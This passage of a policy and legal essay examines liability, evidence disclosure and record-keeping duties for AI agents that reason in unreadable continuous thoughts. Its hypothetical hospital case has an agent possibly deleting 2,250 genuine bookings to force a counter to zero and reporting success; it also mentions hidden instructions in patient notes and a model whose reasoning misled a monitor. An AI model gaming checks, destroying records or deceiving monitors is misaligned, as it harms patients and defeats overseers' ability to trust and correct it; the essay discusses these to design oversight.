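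Unlike a regulator, someone who has suffered harm can't issue subpoenas, and they normally have to prove their case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody was careless.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help a company whose purchasing agent paid the wrong supplier. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used professionally. The company would have to rely on its contract or on national law, where it might need to prove fault. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

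Suppose a homeowner buys a home-management agent in January 2027 and tells it to keep the bills down while she is away. The agent reads a forecast of −9 °C, takes 40 latent steps and switches off the boiler. The pipes freeze and burst, and the repairs cost €12,000. She sues the manufacturer and asks for the agent's reasoning, but the manufacturer answers that the agent never wrote it down.

Article 9 of the Directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal" once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company can't disclose a text that doesn't exist, so truthfully saying that there is no written reasoning doesn't trigger this presumption. But the answer must be complete, so a manufacturer that saved the 40 vectors and doesn't mention them is withholding evidence. The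 manufacturer would also have to hand over the log, the agent's standing instructions and relevant test results, with protection for trade secrets.

It is less clear whether the court could make the manufacturer recompute the vectors. According to the Directive's recitals, evidence includes documents that a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A replay uses existing weights and inputs but produces something new, so the manufacturer could argue that it is an experiment rather than a compilation. The court would also have to consider whether the cost was proportionate to a €12,000 claim.

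The homeowner has other ways to shift the burden under Article 10:

- The court presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals include a product that lacks legally required logging.
- The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
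- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The logging rule wouldn't help her, because a home-management agent like this one isn't a high-risk system. For a high-risk system, a great deal of money could depend on what "event" means in Article 12. If latent steps count as events, a provider that records none of them risks a presumption that its product was defective.

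She has a good argument that switching off a boiler in hard frost is an obvious malfunction, but the manufacturer would reply that the agent did as it was told and saved money. If neither argument persuades the court, she can turn to the last presumption, where the recitals strongly support her. Their examples of excessive difficulty include a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Under the recitals, she also doesn't have to explain why the system's features make the link difficult to prove.

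She still has to show that a defect is likely, and reruns could help. Suppose an expert restarts the agent from the point just before it acted, and it switches off the boiler in 40 of 100 runs. The expert then repeats the runs without the request to keep the bills down, and the agent switches off the boiler in 38. That difference could easily be chance, so the request probably wasn't the main reason, and the manufacturer's explanation looks weak. But the expert needs the version that was running in January, which the manufacturer may not have kept if it has updated the agent since.

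Once the homeowner has shown that a defect is likely and the court presumes one, the manufacturer has to rebut that presumption. It might show that a faulty thermostat reported 19 °C throughout the house. But it has no record to support an argument that the agent reasoned sensibly from the information it had. The missing record, which at first made the homeowner's case harder to prove, now makes the manufacturer's defence harder.

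In this case, neither side may need the agent's reasoning much. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and an agent that lets a house freeze fails this standard whether it misread the forecast or ignored it. The missing reasoning matters more if the action could have been reasonable. For instance, if the agent had only lowered the heating to 12 °C and a badly insulated pipe had burst, a record of its reasoning might show whether it had considered the risk.

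### When electronic evidence is lost

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic information in American federal courts. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information for a current or expected lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost it permanently. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to make up for the harm. The court must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information before it can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to that party.

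The homeowner's request would fail at the start. The server overwrote the vectors almost immediately, long before anyone thought about suing, so the manufacturer had no duty to save them. A different design would have left a readable record, but that doesn't matter. Courts can penalize a company under Rule 37(e) for losing evidence, but a company is generally free not to create it.

She could object that the reasoning did exist briefly, as numbers in memory. A federal court in California accepted a similar argument in 2007 in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a copyright case against a file-sharing site. The site's servers held data about users' requests in working memory but never saved it. The court ruled that this data was electronically stored information and ordered the site to start saving it, but did not punish the site for failing to do so earlier. A court might likewise order a company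 to save an agent's vectors while a case is pending. Because the order would only cover vectors produced after it was issued, it would help in a dispute about a hiring agent that rejects people every day, but not in one about a single night in January.

Once the homeowner complains, the manufacturer can expect a lawsuit. If it deletes the agent's old weights in a routine upgrade a month later, it may well have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. The table compares what could follow in each system.

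| What happened to the evidence | Revised EU Directive | US federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saved the vectors before the complaint | No presumption from the gap itself, but technical complexity can still support one | No duty to preserve, so no sanction |
| The company has saved vectors and refuses a court's order to disclose them | The court presumes a defect | The court can impose sanctions |
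| The company carelessly deletes the only copy after the complaint | No specific rule, so national law decides | Measures to make up for the harm |
| The company deletes it to keep it from the claimant | No specific rule, so national law decides | The jury may have to presume that it was unfavourable |

Rule 37(e) also doesn't apply if the party can restore or replace the lost information. A company that has deleted the vectors but kept the weights and the log could offer a replay instead. That would be a fair replacement if the agent had reasoned in words. But a replay of continuous thoughts can drift from the original run, so the claimant could argue that the recomputed vectors aren't the ones that led to the decision. No court seems to have ruled on this.

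An American claimant still has some options without the agent's reasoning. Many state courts let a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that normally happens only if it is defective, although they disagree about whether software is a product. The federal discovery rules also let a party test or sample electronic information held by the other side, so she could ask to run experiments on the agent. But she gets less help than under the Directive, which doesn't require her to show that anyone destroyed evidence on purpose.

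### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

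An employer could tell a rejected applicant that the agent ranked all the candidates, that a recruiter looked only at the top 20, and that the applicant's lack of a required certificate counted heavily. That explanation might well be enough. The employer needs a sound basis for the claim about the certificate, but it doesn't need to describe each latent step and probably couldn't obtain the vectors anyway.

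EU data protection law already provides a stronger right when a decision is fully automated. The EU Court of Justice explained what that right includes in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that Dun & Bradstreet might tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claimed trade secrets, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would then weigh her interest in an explanation against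 the company's interest in secrecy.

On this reasoning, giving an applicant 200 continuous thoughts would be useless, because they are harder to understand than a formula. A written chain of thought wouldn't necessarily be enough either, since it can be long and can leave out what influenced the model.

The Court's suggestion about different data is much easier to follow, because an employer can test it without reading the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent rejects an application in 90 of 100 reruns, but in only 35 of 100 after a 14-month gap is removed from the employment history. The employer could then tell the applicant that the gap made a large difference. This test works equally well whether the agent reasons in words or vectors, as long as someone has kept the application and the version of the agent that rejected it.

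### Decoded activations as a legal explanation

None of the rules above require decoded activations, and decoded activations alone wouldn't satisfy the rules that require an explanation. A natural language autoencoder might return the kind of sentence that a court or an applicant expects, such as "the candidate's career gap suggests low commitment". But the Court of Justice requires the principles that the system actually applied, and an autoencoder can invent details. If the gap had no effect in the reruns, an employer who cited it would be giving the applicant a false reason in good faith.

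Judges may have the same difficulty. Under Article 9 of the revised Directive, a court can require a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A court could therefore order a manufacturer that discloses 40 vectors to decode them. The court could then read the result but might trust it more than it should, so it should also ask for the decoder's error rates and full output.

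In an American federal court, an expert who relied on a decoder would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires reliable methods applied reliably to the facts. Judges often consider whether anyone has tested a method, how often it is wrong, and whether other specialists accept it. Researchers have published some error rates for decoders on ordinary models, but hardly any on models that reason in continuous thoughts. An expert could more easily satisfy the rule by using a decoder to choose which evidence to edit, then testifying about what the agent did when rerun with those edits.

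Decoded text is easier to justify in an incident report than in a lawsuit. A provider investigating under Article 73, or writing a root-cause analysis under the Code of Practice, can include it as one piece of evidence and state how uncertain it is. The authorities can ask for more, and the provider can correct its account, as Anthropic did in September. A claimant who loses because a decoded sentence was wrong has fewer chances to correct the error.

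## What a record-keeping duty could require

A company can obey most incident-reporting laws without keeping anything that would explain why its agent acted. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws make AI developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developers must keep. Legislators could close this gap with one or more of five duties, from the lightest to the heaviest:

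1. Keep an event log.
2. Keep a replay package as well.
3. Store the agent's continuous thoughts, and hold them for longer once someone reports an incident.
4. Keep a tested decoder for each version of the model, and let investigators use it.
5. Limit unreadable reasoning in high-stakes uses, or require the agent to reason in text.

Ezell and colleagues have proposed keeping event logs and most of the contents of a replay package. The duties to store continuous thoughts and keep decoders are hypothetical. They would extend Ezell and colleagues' retention scheme and the published decoder experiments to agents that reason in vectors. A legal limit on unreadable reasoning would go further than the voluntary disclosure that Redwood Research wants from AI companies.

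### An agent deletes 2,400 appointments

Suppose a hospital uses a scheduling agent from a software company. The agent runs on another company's model, which reasons in continuous thoughts on its developer's servers and discards them after every tool call. One Sunday evening, the appointments manager asks the agent to remove duplicate bookings before a new system starts on Monday. The agent deletes 150 duplicates, but a bug makes the duplicate counter still show 37. The agent then takes 300 latent reasoning steps and deletes another 2,250 bookings, none of them duplicates. The counter drops to zero, and the agent reports that it has finished. On Monday, patients arrive for appointments that no longer exist, and the hospital's last backup is from Friday.

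There are several possible explanations:

- The search tool left out appointment times, so a patient's separate visits looked identical.
- Someone had hidden an instruction to delete bookings in a patient's notes.
- The agent thought the 37 meant that it had defined "duplicate" too narrowly, so it began to count any second booking by the same patient.
- The agent knew the bookings were genuine and deleted them to bring the count to zero.

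A better search tool or a clearer instruction would prevent some of these cases. But an agent that knowingly destroys records to make a counter show the required number shouldn't have any access to the booking system.

In Redwood's proposal, a full explanation of misbehaviour covers what the model tends to do, which motives account for it, which contexts trigger it, and which training conditions produced it.

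### Event logs alone

With a complete log, investigators could read everything the agent received to confirm or rule out the faulty search tool and the hidden instruction. They could also list the deleted appointments. The hospital needs that list more urgently than an explanation because it has to phone the patients. The log would show the counter at 37 before the large deletion and at zero after it. It wouldn't show whether the agent was confused or cheating, since both would leave the same entries.

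The software company's harness would write this log, and the hospital's booking system would keep its own list of deletions for comparison. Keeping the log takes little computing power. It could fail as other logs can, for instance if the agent had permission to edit it.

An event log could also reassure people too much. The hospital might read the log, blame the faulty counter, fix the bug and keep the agent. If the agent had destroyed the bookings knowingly, it might cause similar damage when another counter fails, perhaps in the pharmacy. A law that requires only event logs should therefore make companies state which explanations the log can't rule out.

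### Patient data in the log

The log would contain patients' names and perhaps the reasons for their visits. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) discusses this problem in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its examples include a hospital agent that processes insurance claims. The hospital needs records of the agent's tool calls and reasoning to detect hidden instructions and odd bills, but those records can contain health information. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits the use of such information to the minimum necessary. In the EU, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires suitable security measures, and Article 5 limits how much personal data an organisation collects and how long it keeps it.

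ICLE argues that these laws rarely forbid monitoring outright, but that companies record less than they should because they can't predict how regulators will classify a log. American enforcement has put conflicting pressures on companies. The Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, but ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to collect less data and delete what it no longer needed.

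Small companies probably suffer most from this uncertainty, since they can't spread the legal costs over many customers. ICLE cites a study that found the GDPR led about a third of apps to leave Google Play. The study is about privacy rules in general, and nobody has measured the effect on agent logs. But the reasoning is plausible, because an unnecessary log entry can lead to a lawsuit and a missing one seldom does.

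ICLE prefers technical standards from NIST to detailed mandates from legislators. But a mandate could remove some of the legal uncertainty for a European hospital. A company that keeps logs by choice usually relies on its "legitimate interest" in security, and has to document a three-step balancing test without knowing whether a regulator will accept it. If a statute required the log, the company could rely on a legal obligation instead, which the GDPR treats as a separate ground for processing data and as an exception to the right to erasure. The hospital would still need a specific ground for handling health data, so the statute would have to name the fields and the retention period.

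ICLE also offers a test for telling needless restrictions on monitoring from valuable ones. A restriction is needless if the data mainly help to detect or trace breaches, the company tightly limits access, storage time and other uses, and the data reveal little about anyone. A record that the agent called "delete" 2,250 times easily meets these conditions, but patients' names do not, so the log might use booking numbers instead.

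Booking numbers alone would be almost useless in this incident, because the agent deleted the records they referred to. The log of a destructive action has to include a copy of whatever the agent destroyed. The software company could encrypt that copy and store it separately from the rest of the log, with a shorter retention period.

The log also records the manager's work. France's data protection authority fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, which a court later reduced, and ICLE cites the penalty as a sign that even security or operational reasons may not justify monitoring employees. A record-keeping law could bar the hospital from using the agent's log to assess staff.

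### Adding a replay package

Investigators with a replay package could restart the agent just before the 300 latent steps and change one thing at a time. They could restart it from recorded text because this agent discards its thoughts after every tool call. The table gives invented results for 100 reruns of each version.

| Change before restarting | Reruns in which the agent deletes genuine bookings |
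|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Remove the counter | 21 |
| Add a precise definition of "duplicate" | 58 |

Removing the counter lowers the rate by 41 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so the counter was almost certainly a cause. That alone doesn't show the agent was cheating, since an honest agent might also take the 37 as a sign that it had missed something. Giving the agent the definition of a duplicate separates the two explanations better, because a confused agent should then mostly stop deleting genuine bookings. This one deletes them nearly as often as before, and the drop of four points, with a standard error of about 7, could easily be chance.

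These results would be strong evidence against a misunderstanding. They would also show how often the agent does this and which context triggers it, which are two of Redwood's questions. But the agent might have had a reason that nobody thought to test, such as a belief that the new system would restore the deleted bookings on Monday.

Replay packages raise a harder privacy problem than logs, because a snapshot of the booking system contains the details of every patient, including those whose appointments survived. The model developer will not want to give the hospital the weights, and the hospital will not want to give the developer the snapshot. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers give investigators secure access, either on site or through a custom interface with technical support. They point to the joint tests that the British and American AI safety institutes ran on OpenAI's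 o1 before its release. The hospital could replace patients' names with invented ones before it sends the snapshot, as long as the altered records keep the same pattern of repeat bookings.

Supervised access also resolves most of the objection about trade secrets. Investigators have to run the model, but they don't need to take the weights away or publish the architecture. According to ICLE, American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Access on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement should be compatible with that requirement.

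The package could fail because a customer asked the developer to store nothing. Hospitals are especially likely to want such a zero-retention agreement, since it looks like the safest way to protect patients. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who can get one. A record-keeping law could allow zero retention for agents that only answer questions but not for agents that can delete records.

Some safety laws could also remove the evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would make it illegal even to possess a system with certain traits. Sanders and Casar write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that a new federal agency would supervise the destruction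 of superintelligent AI. If a banned model had caused an incident, destroying every copy would make a replay impossible. Legislators could avoid this by letting the agency keep one sealed copy until the investigation ends.

### Keeping the continuous thoughts

A replay without stored vectors shows what the agent tends to do when it reasons again from the same text. With the original 300 continuous thoughts, investigators could study the reasoning that preceded this particular deletion. They could feed the first 100 recorded thoughts back to the model and let it continue 100 times, then do the same with the first 150. If it deleted genuine bookings in 63 runs from the earlier point and 98 from the later one, something in the 50 steps between them made the deletion nearly certain. The investigators could then replace those 50 vectors with vectors from a rerun in which the agent left the bookings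 alone, and see whether it still deletes them.

Auditors still wouldn't know what the 50 vectors meant, but it helps to know where to look, because existing decoders are too slow to run on every step and too error-prone for auditors to trust all the results.

Storage is cheap, since 90 days of records would take up about 30 GB if the agent takes 20,000 latent steps a night. Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. The hospital noticed this deletion within hours, but if the agent had removed only check-ups booked for the following autumn, nobody might have noticed for a year. Records kept for 90 days would be gone by then, so a rule that extends retention once someone reports an incident would come too late.

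The duty could require developers to keep most vectors for 90 days and those from just before an irreversible action for much longer. This would work well for the hospital's agent because it carries no reasoning over from one action to the next. An agent that does might have settled on the deletion hours earlier, so its developer would have to keep more of the vectors for the longer period.

The hospital can't store the vectors itself because it never receives them. The table shows how a law could divide the work.

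| Organisation | Records it holds | What the law would require of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (deployer) | The manager's request, backups, the booking system's own list of deletions | Keep these records and report the problem quickly |
| Software company (provider of the agent) | System prompt, harness log, code of the counter | Give every run an identifier that all three organisations use, and pass the report on |
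| Model developer | Weights, settings, continuous thoughts | Store the thoughts by default, and stop deleting them once a report arrives |

If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the vectors would be there instead. Whoever runs the model should therefore have to store the vectors, and whoever supplies the software should have to build in the storage function. The AI Act divides its logging duties in a similar way.

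This would suit small deployers, such as a dental practice with four employees, which can't examine a model's internals but can report that its appointments have disappeared. Ezell and colleagues note that users may hold details nobody else has, such as the permissions they gave the agent, and suggest that developers invite users to share these, as many software packages do after a crash. The practice would also need a right to have the evidence kept without first paying a lawyer to identify the model developer. The software company should have to pass the report on to the developer within, say, a day.

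ICLE describes a software provider whose agents work in many customers' systems, where each contract can set different retention limits and deletion dates for the same stream of records. A company serving 40 hospitals could also face 40 deadlines for the vectors. A statutory retention period would replace these deadlines, or at least set a minimum.

Continuous thoughts do worse than tool calls on ICLE's test. The stored vectors would serve mainly to trace incidents, and the developer could restrict access to them, but they might reveal a patient's diagnosis. The developer could encrypt each run's vectors and give the key to the hospital. The developer then couldn't browse old vectors, and the hospital could meet a deletion deadline by destroying the key. Since the hospital might also destroy the key to protect itself, an independent body would need a copy of it.

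The duty could also fail because the developer, who must save the evidence, is also the one it is most likely to harm. The developer might save the wrong vectors, or save them at too low a precision, and discover the mistake only after an incident. Investigators can check the records by feeding the stored vectors to the stored model, whose next tool call should usually match the one in the harness log. A developer could do the same check on a few random runs every week.

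### A tested decoder for every version

Investigators would need a decoder to interpret the 50 vectors that determined the outcome. If an autoencoder described several of them with phrases like "the bookings are real but the count must reach zero", those descriptions would be weak evidence without the autoencoder's error rate on similar tasks with the same version of the model.

The developer could measure that rate before release by having the agent clean up test databases in which the cause of any wrong deletion is known. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need at least 300 honest runs with none wrongly flagged as cheating. A decoder that wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs would have about a 5% chance of making no such errors in 300 runs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The developer would also need a separate set of dishonest runs to measure how often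 the decoder misses real cheating.

Dishonest runs that make a good test are hard to produce. Redwood wants the planted misbehaviour to be at least as hard to detect as misbehaviour in current production models, and to resemble what plausible training mistakes would cause. It admits that testers may find it difficult to meet these criteria and also know the correct explanation for the misbehaviour. If the developer just tells the agent to cheat, the decoder might pass the test by repeating that instruction.

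Most of the cost would come from this testing, because a company that updates its model every few weeks would need new results each time. The company could keep using its old decoder if that decoder still passed. Smaller developers would find the duty much harder to meet than OpenAI or Anthropic would, so legislators might limit it to the most capable models or let an outside laboratory run the tests.

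The developer would keep the decoder with the model's weights and let investigators use it under supervision. Privacy is another reason access has to be narrow. ICLE cites research in which attackers extracted private information at much higher rates through monitoring components, such as filters, than by attacking the model directly. A decoder that turns vectors into sentences about patients would be an obvious target.

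Of the five duties, this one carries the greatest risk of producing records that reassure people but don't inform them. A hospital board that reads "no intent to delete genuine bookings detected" will probably believe it, particularly if the decoder is certified. An outside body could test whether the records are useful by holding a yearly drill. It would cause a deletion in a copy of the booking system for a reason only it knows, give investigators exactly the records the law requires, and publish how often they found the reason. Redwood suggests similar exercises, called auditing games, to compare how well people can explain the behaviour of different architectures. The first results might be poor, as they were in Anthropic's test with a planted motive.

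It is therefore reasonable to ask developers to work on a decoder, but a decoder is a weak basis for a legal duty at present. If a statute specified today's decoding methods, companies might keep certifying them after better ones appeared. Requiring companies to keep the vectors now would be safer, since investigators can decode them later with whatever method works best.

### Limiting unreadable reasoning

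The heaviest duty would restrict how the agent reasons. In the Lawfare article *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Winter and Cullen O'Keefe argue that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Hashim reports that some people see any step that weakens the monitoring of written reasoning as "crossing the Rubicon", because it breaks a norm that no company should sacrifice monitoring for performance. Redwood would let each company decide on the trade-off but wants companies to disclose it publicly, including roughly what share of research staff and computing power goes into designs that could hide more reasoning.

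American bills have concentrated on other risks. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, it lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Neither concerns whether anyone can read a model's reasoning, and Sanders and Casar don't mention readability in their summary. Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit systems able to subvert shutdown commands. The hospital's agent could delete appointments without any of these abilities. But the new agency would set rules for safe development and deployment, which could perhaps cover latent reasoning.

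A House bill from July would require transparency and outside audits from frontier developers, and would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). An outside auditor could check whether a developer keeps the vectors it is supposed to. Suspending a model after an incident would stop further harm without destroying the evidence.

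A law could limit an agent's opaque serial depth. Suppose a regulator set the cap at 17,000 steps for agents that can delete medical records. That is about the highest figure for open-weight models that reason in text. If one pass through the hospital agent's model has a depth of 3,936 steps, its 300 continuous thoughts have a total depth of about 1.18 million. The cap would allow only four continuous thoughts before the model had to write something readable.

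The cap is easy to check, but it might not have prevented the deletion, because deciding to delete everything a counter might count takes very little reasoning. The provider could also get around the cap by having a readable agent ask an unrestricted model which bookings to delete. To prevent this, the regulator would have to apply the cap to the whole chain of models. Redwood similarly suggests that companies could report the depth of a computation that several models carry out together.

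A narrower rule would let the agent reason in any form, but require it to write a checkable reason before any irreversible action. For each deletion, it would have to name the other booking that makes this one a duplicate. Ordinary software could then compare the patient, clinic and time, and block the deletion if they didn't match. This would have saved the 2,250 appointments. The check would work even if the written reason didn't reflect the agent's latent reasoning, because the software only checks the booking details. The rule works less well for decisions that call for judgement, such as which patients can wait another month.

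Requiring agents to reason fully in text would help investigators more, but many people doubt that written reasoning was ever reliable enough to be worth mandating. Korbak and colleagues call monitoring it imperfect and recommend it alongside other safety methods, a much weaker position than asking for a law. Critics can also cite Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning helped persuade a monitor that its attacks on real systems were simulated.

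This is a good argument against treating written reasoning as proof, but a less convincing one against keeping it, because investigators also use it to decide what to test. If the hospital's agent had written that the new system would restore the bookings on Monday, investigators could have changed that belief in a rerun and seen whether the deletions stopped. Without that sentence, they might never have thought to test the belief.

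A mandate could make the text less reliable, however. If inspectors penalise companies for alarming sentences, developers will train their models not to write them. The law should therefore require that the text exist and that the developer keep it, but set no standard for its content. Regulators could use the tests Redwood suggests to check whether the text is still informative. In these tests, researchers would take real cases of misbehaviour, check how explicitly the written reasoning states the decision, and look for the largest steps of reasoning that the model didn't write down. They would also train the model to hide some kinds of misbehaviour and see whether it then hides others.

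A rule requiring readable reasoning would make agents slower and perhaps less capable. Written steps take longer than continuous thoughts, so a hospital might pay more for each task or wait longer. Judging by the arithmetic tests of Coconut and CODI, agents that follow the rule would give up little accuracy today, but they could give up much more if developers improve reasoning in continuous thoughts. That is a reason to decide early, before hospitals depend on agents that can't meet the rule.

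Small deployers would benefit most from readable reasoning, because they could understand the evidence themselves. But some developers withhold raw reasoning from customers, so the law would need to require those developers to store it and show it to investigators.

### Matching the duty to the action

The table compares the five duties for the hospital's agent.

| Duty | Who has proposed it | What it adds | Main cost | How it could fail |
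|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Ezell and colleagues | What the agent read and deleted | Patient data in the log | People mistake the sequence of events for an explanation |
| Replay package | Ezell and colleagues, for most of it | What sets off the deletions, and how often | A snapshot full of patient data; access to the weights | The developer has deleted the version, or nobody tests the real cause |
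| Stored continuous thoughts | Hypothetical | When this run became committed to the deletion | Sensitive vectors that are hard to redact | The developer deletes them before anyone notices the harm |
| Tested decoder | Hypothetical | Possible signs of a motive | Repeated testing for every version | A confident sentence is wrong |
| Limit on unreadable reasoning | Redwood Research, for voluntary disclosure only | Written reasons, or a check before the deletion | Slower and perhaps less capable agents | The agent writes a misleading account |

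Legislators could vary the duty from agent to agent, and what an agent can irreversibly do seems a better trigger than its sector. An agent that only manages appointments probably isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, yet it can do more damage in a minute than many systems that are. Any agent that can destroy records or send money could need an event log and a replay package. If it reasons in continuous thoughts, its developer would also have to store them, because otherwise nobody can reliably reconstruct the original run. Requiring a checkable reason before each irreversible action would add little burden where ordinary software can verify the reason.

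Even all five duties would not answer one of Redwood's questions, how training produced the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each version that describes the data, feedback and learning methods behind the update. Redwood would also let investigators see records of the model's training runs. If the hospital's agent had learned to cheat because a training task rewarded it for bringing a counter to zero, the evidence would be in those records, which the hospital and the software company never had.
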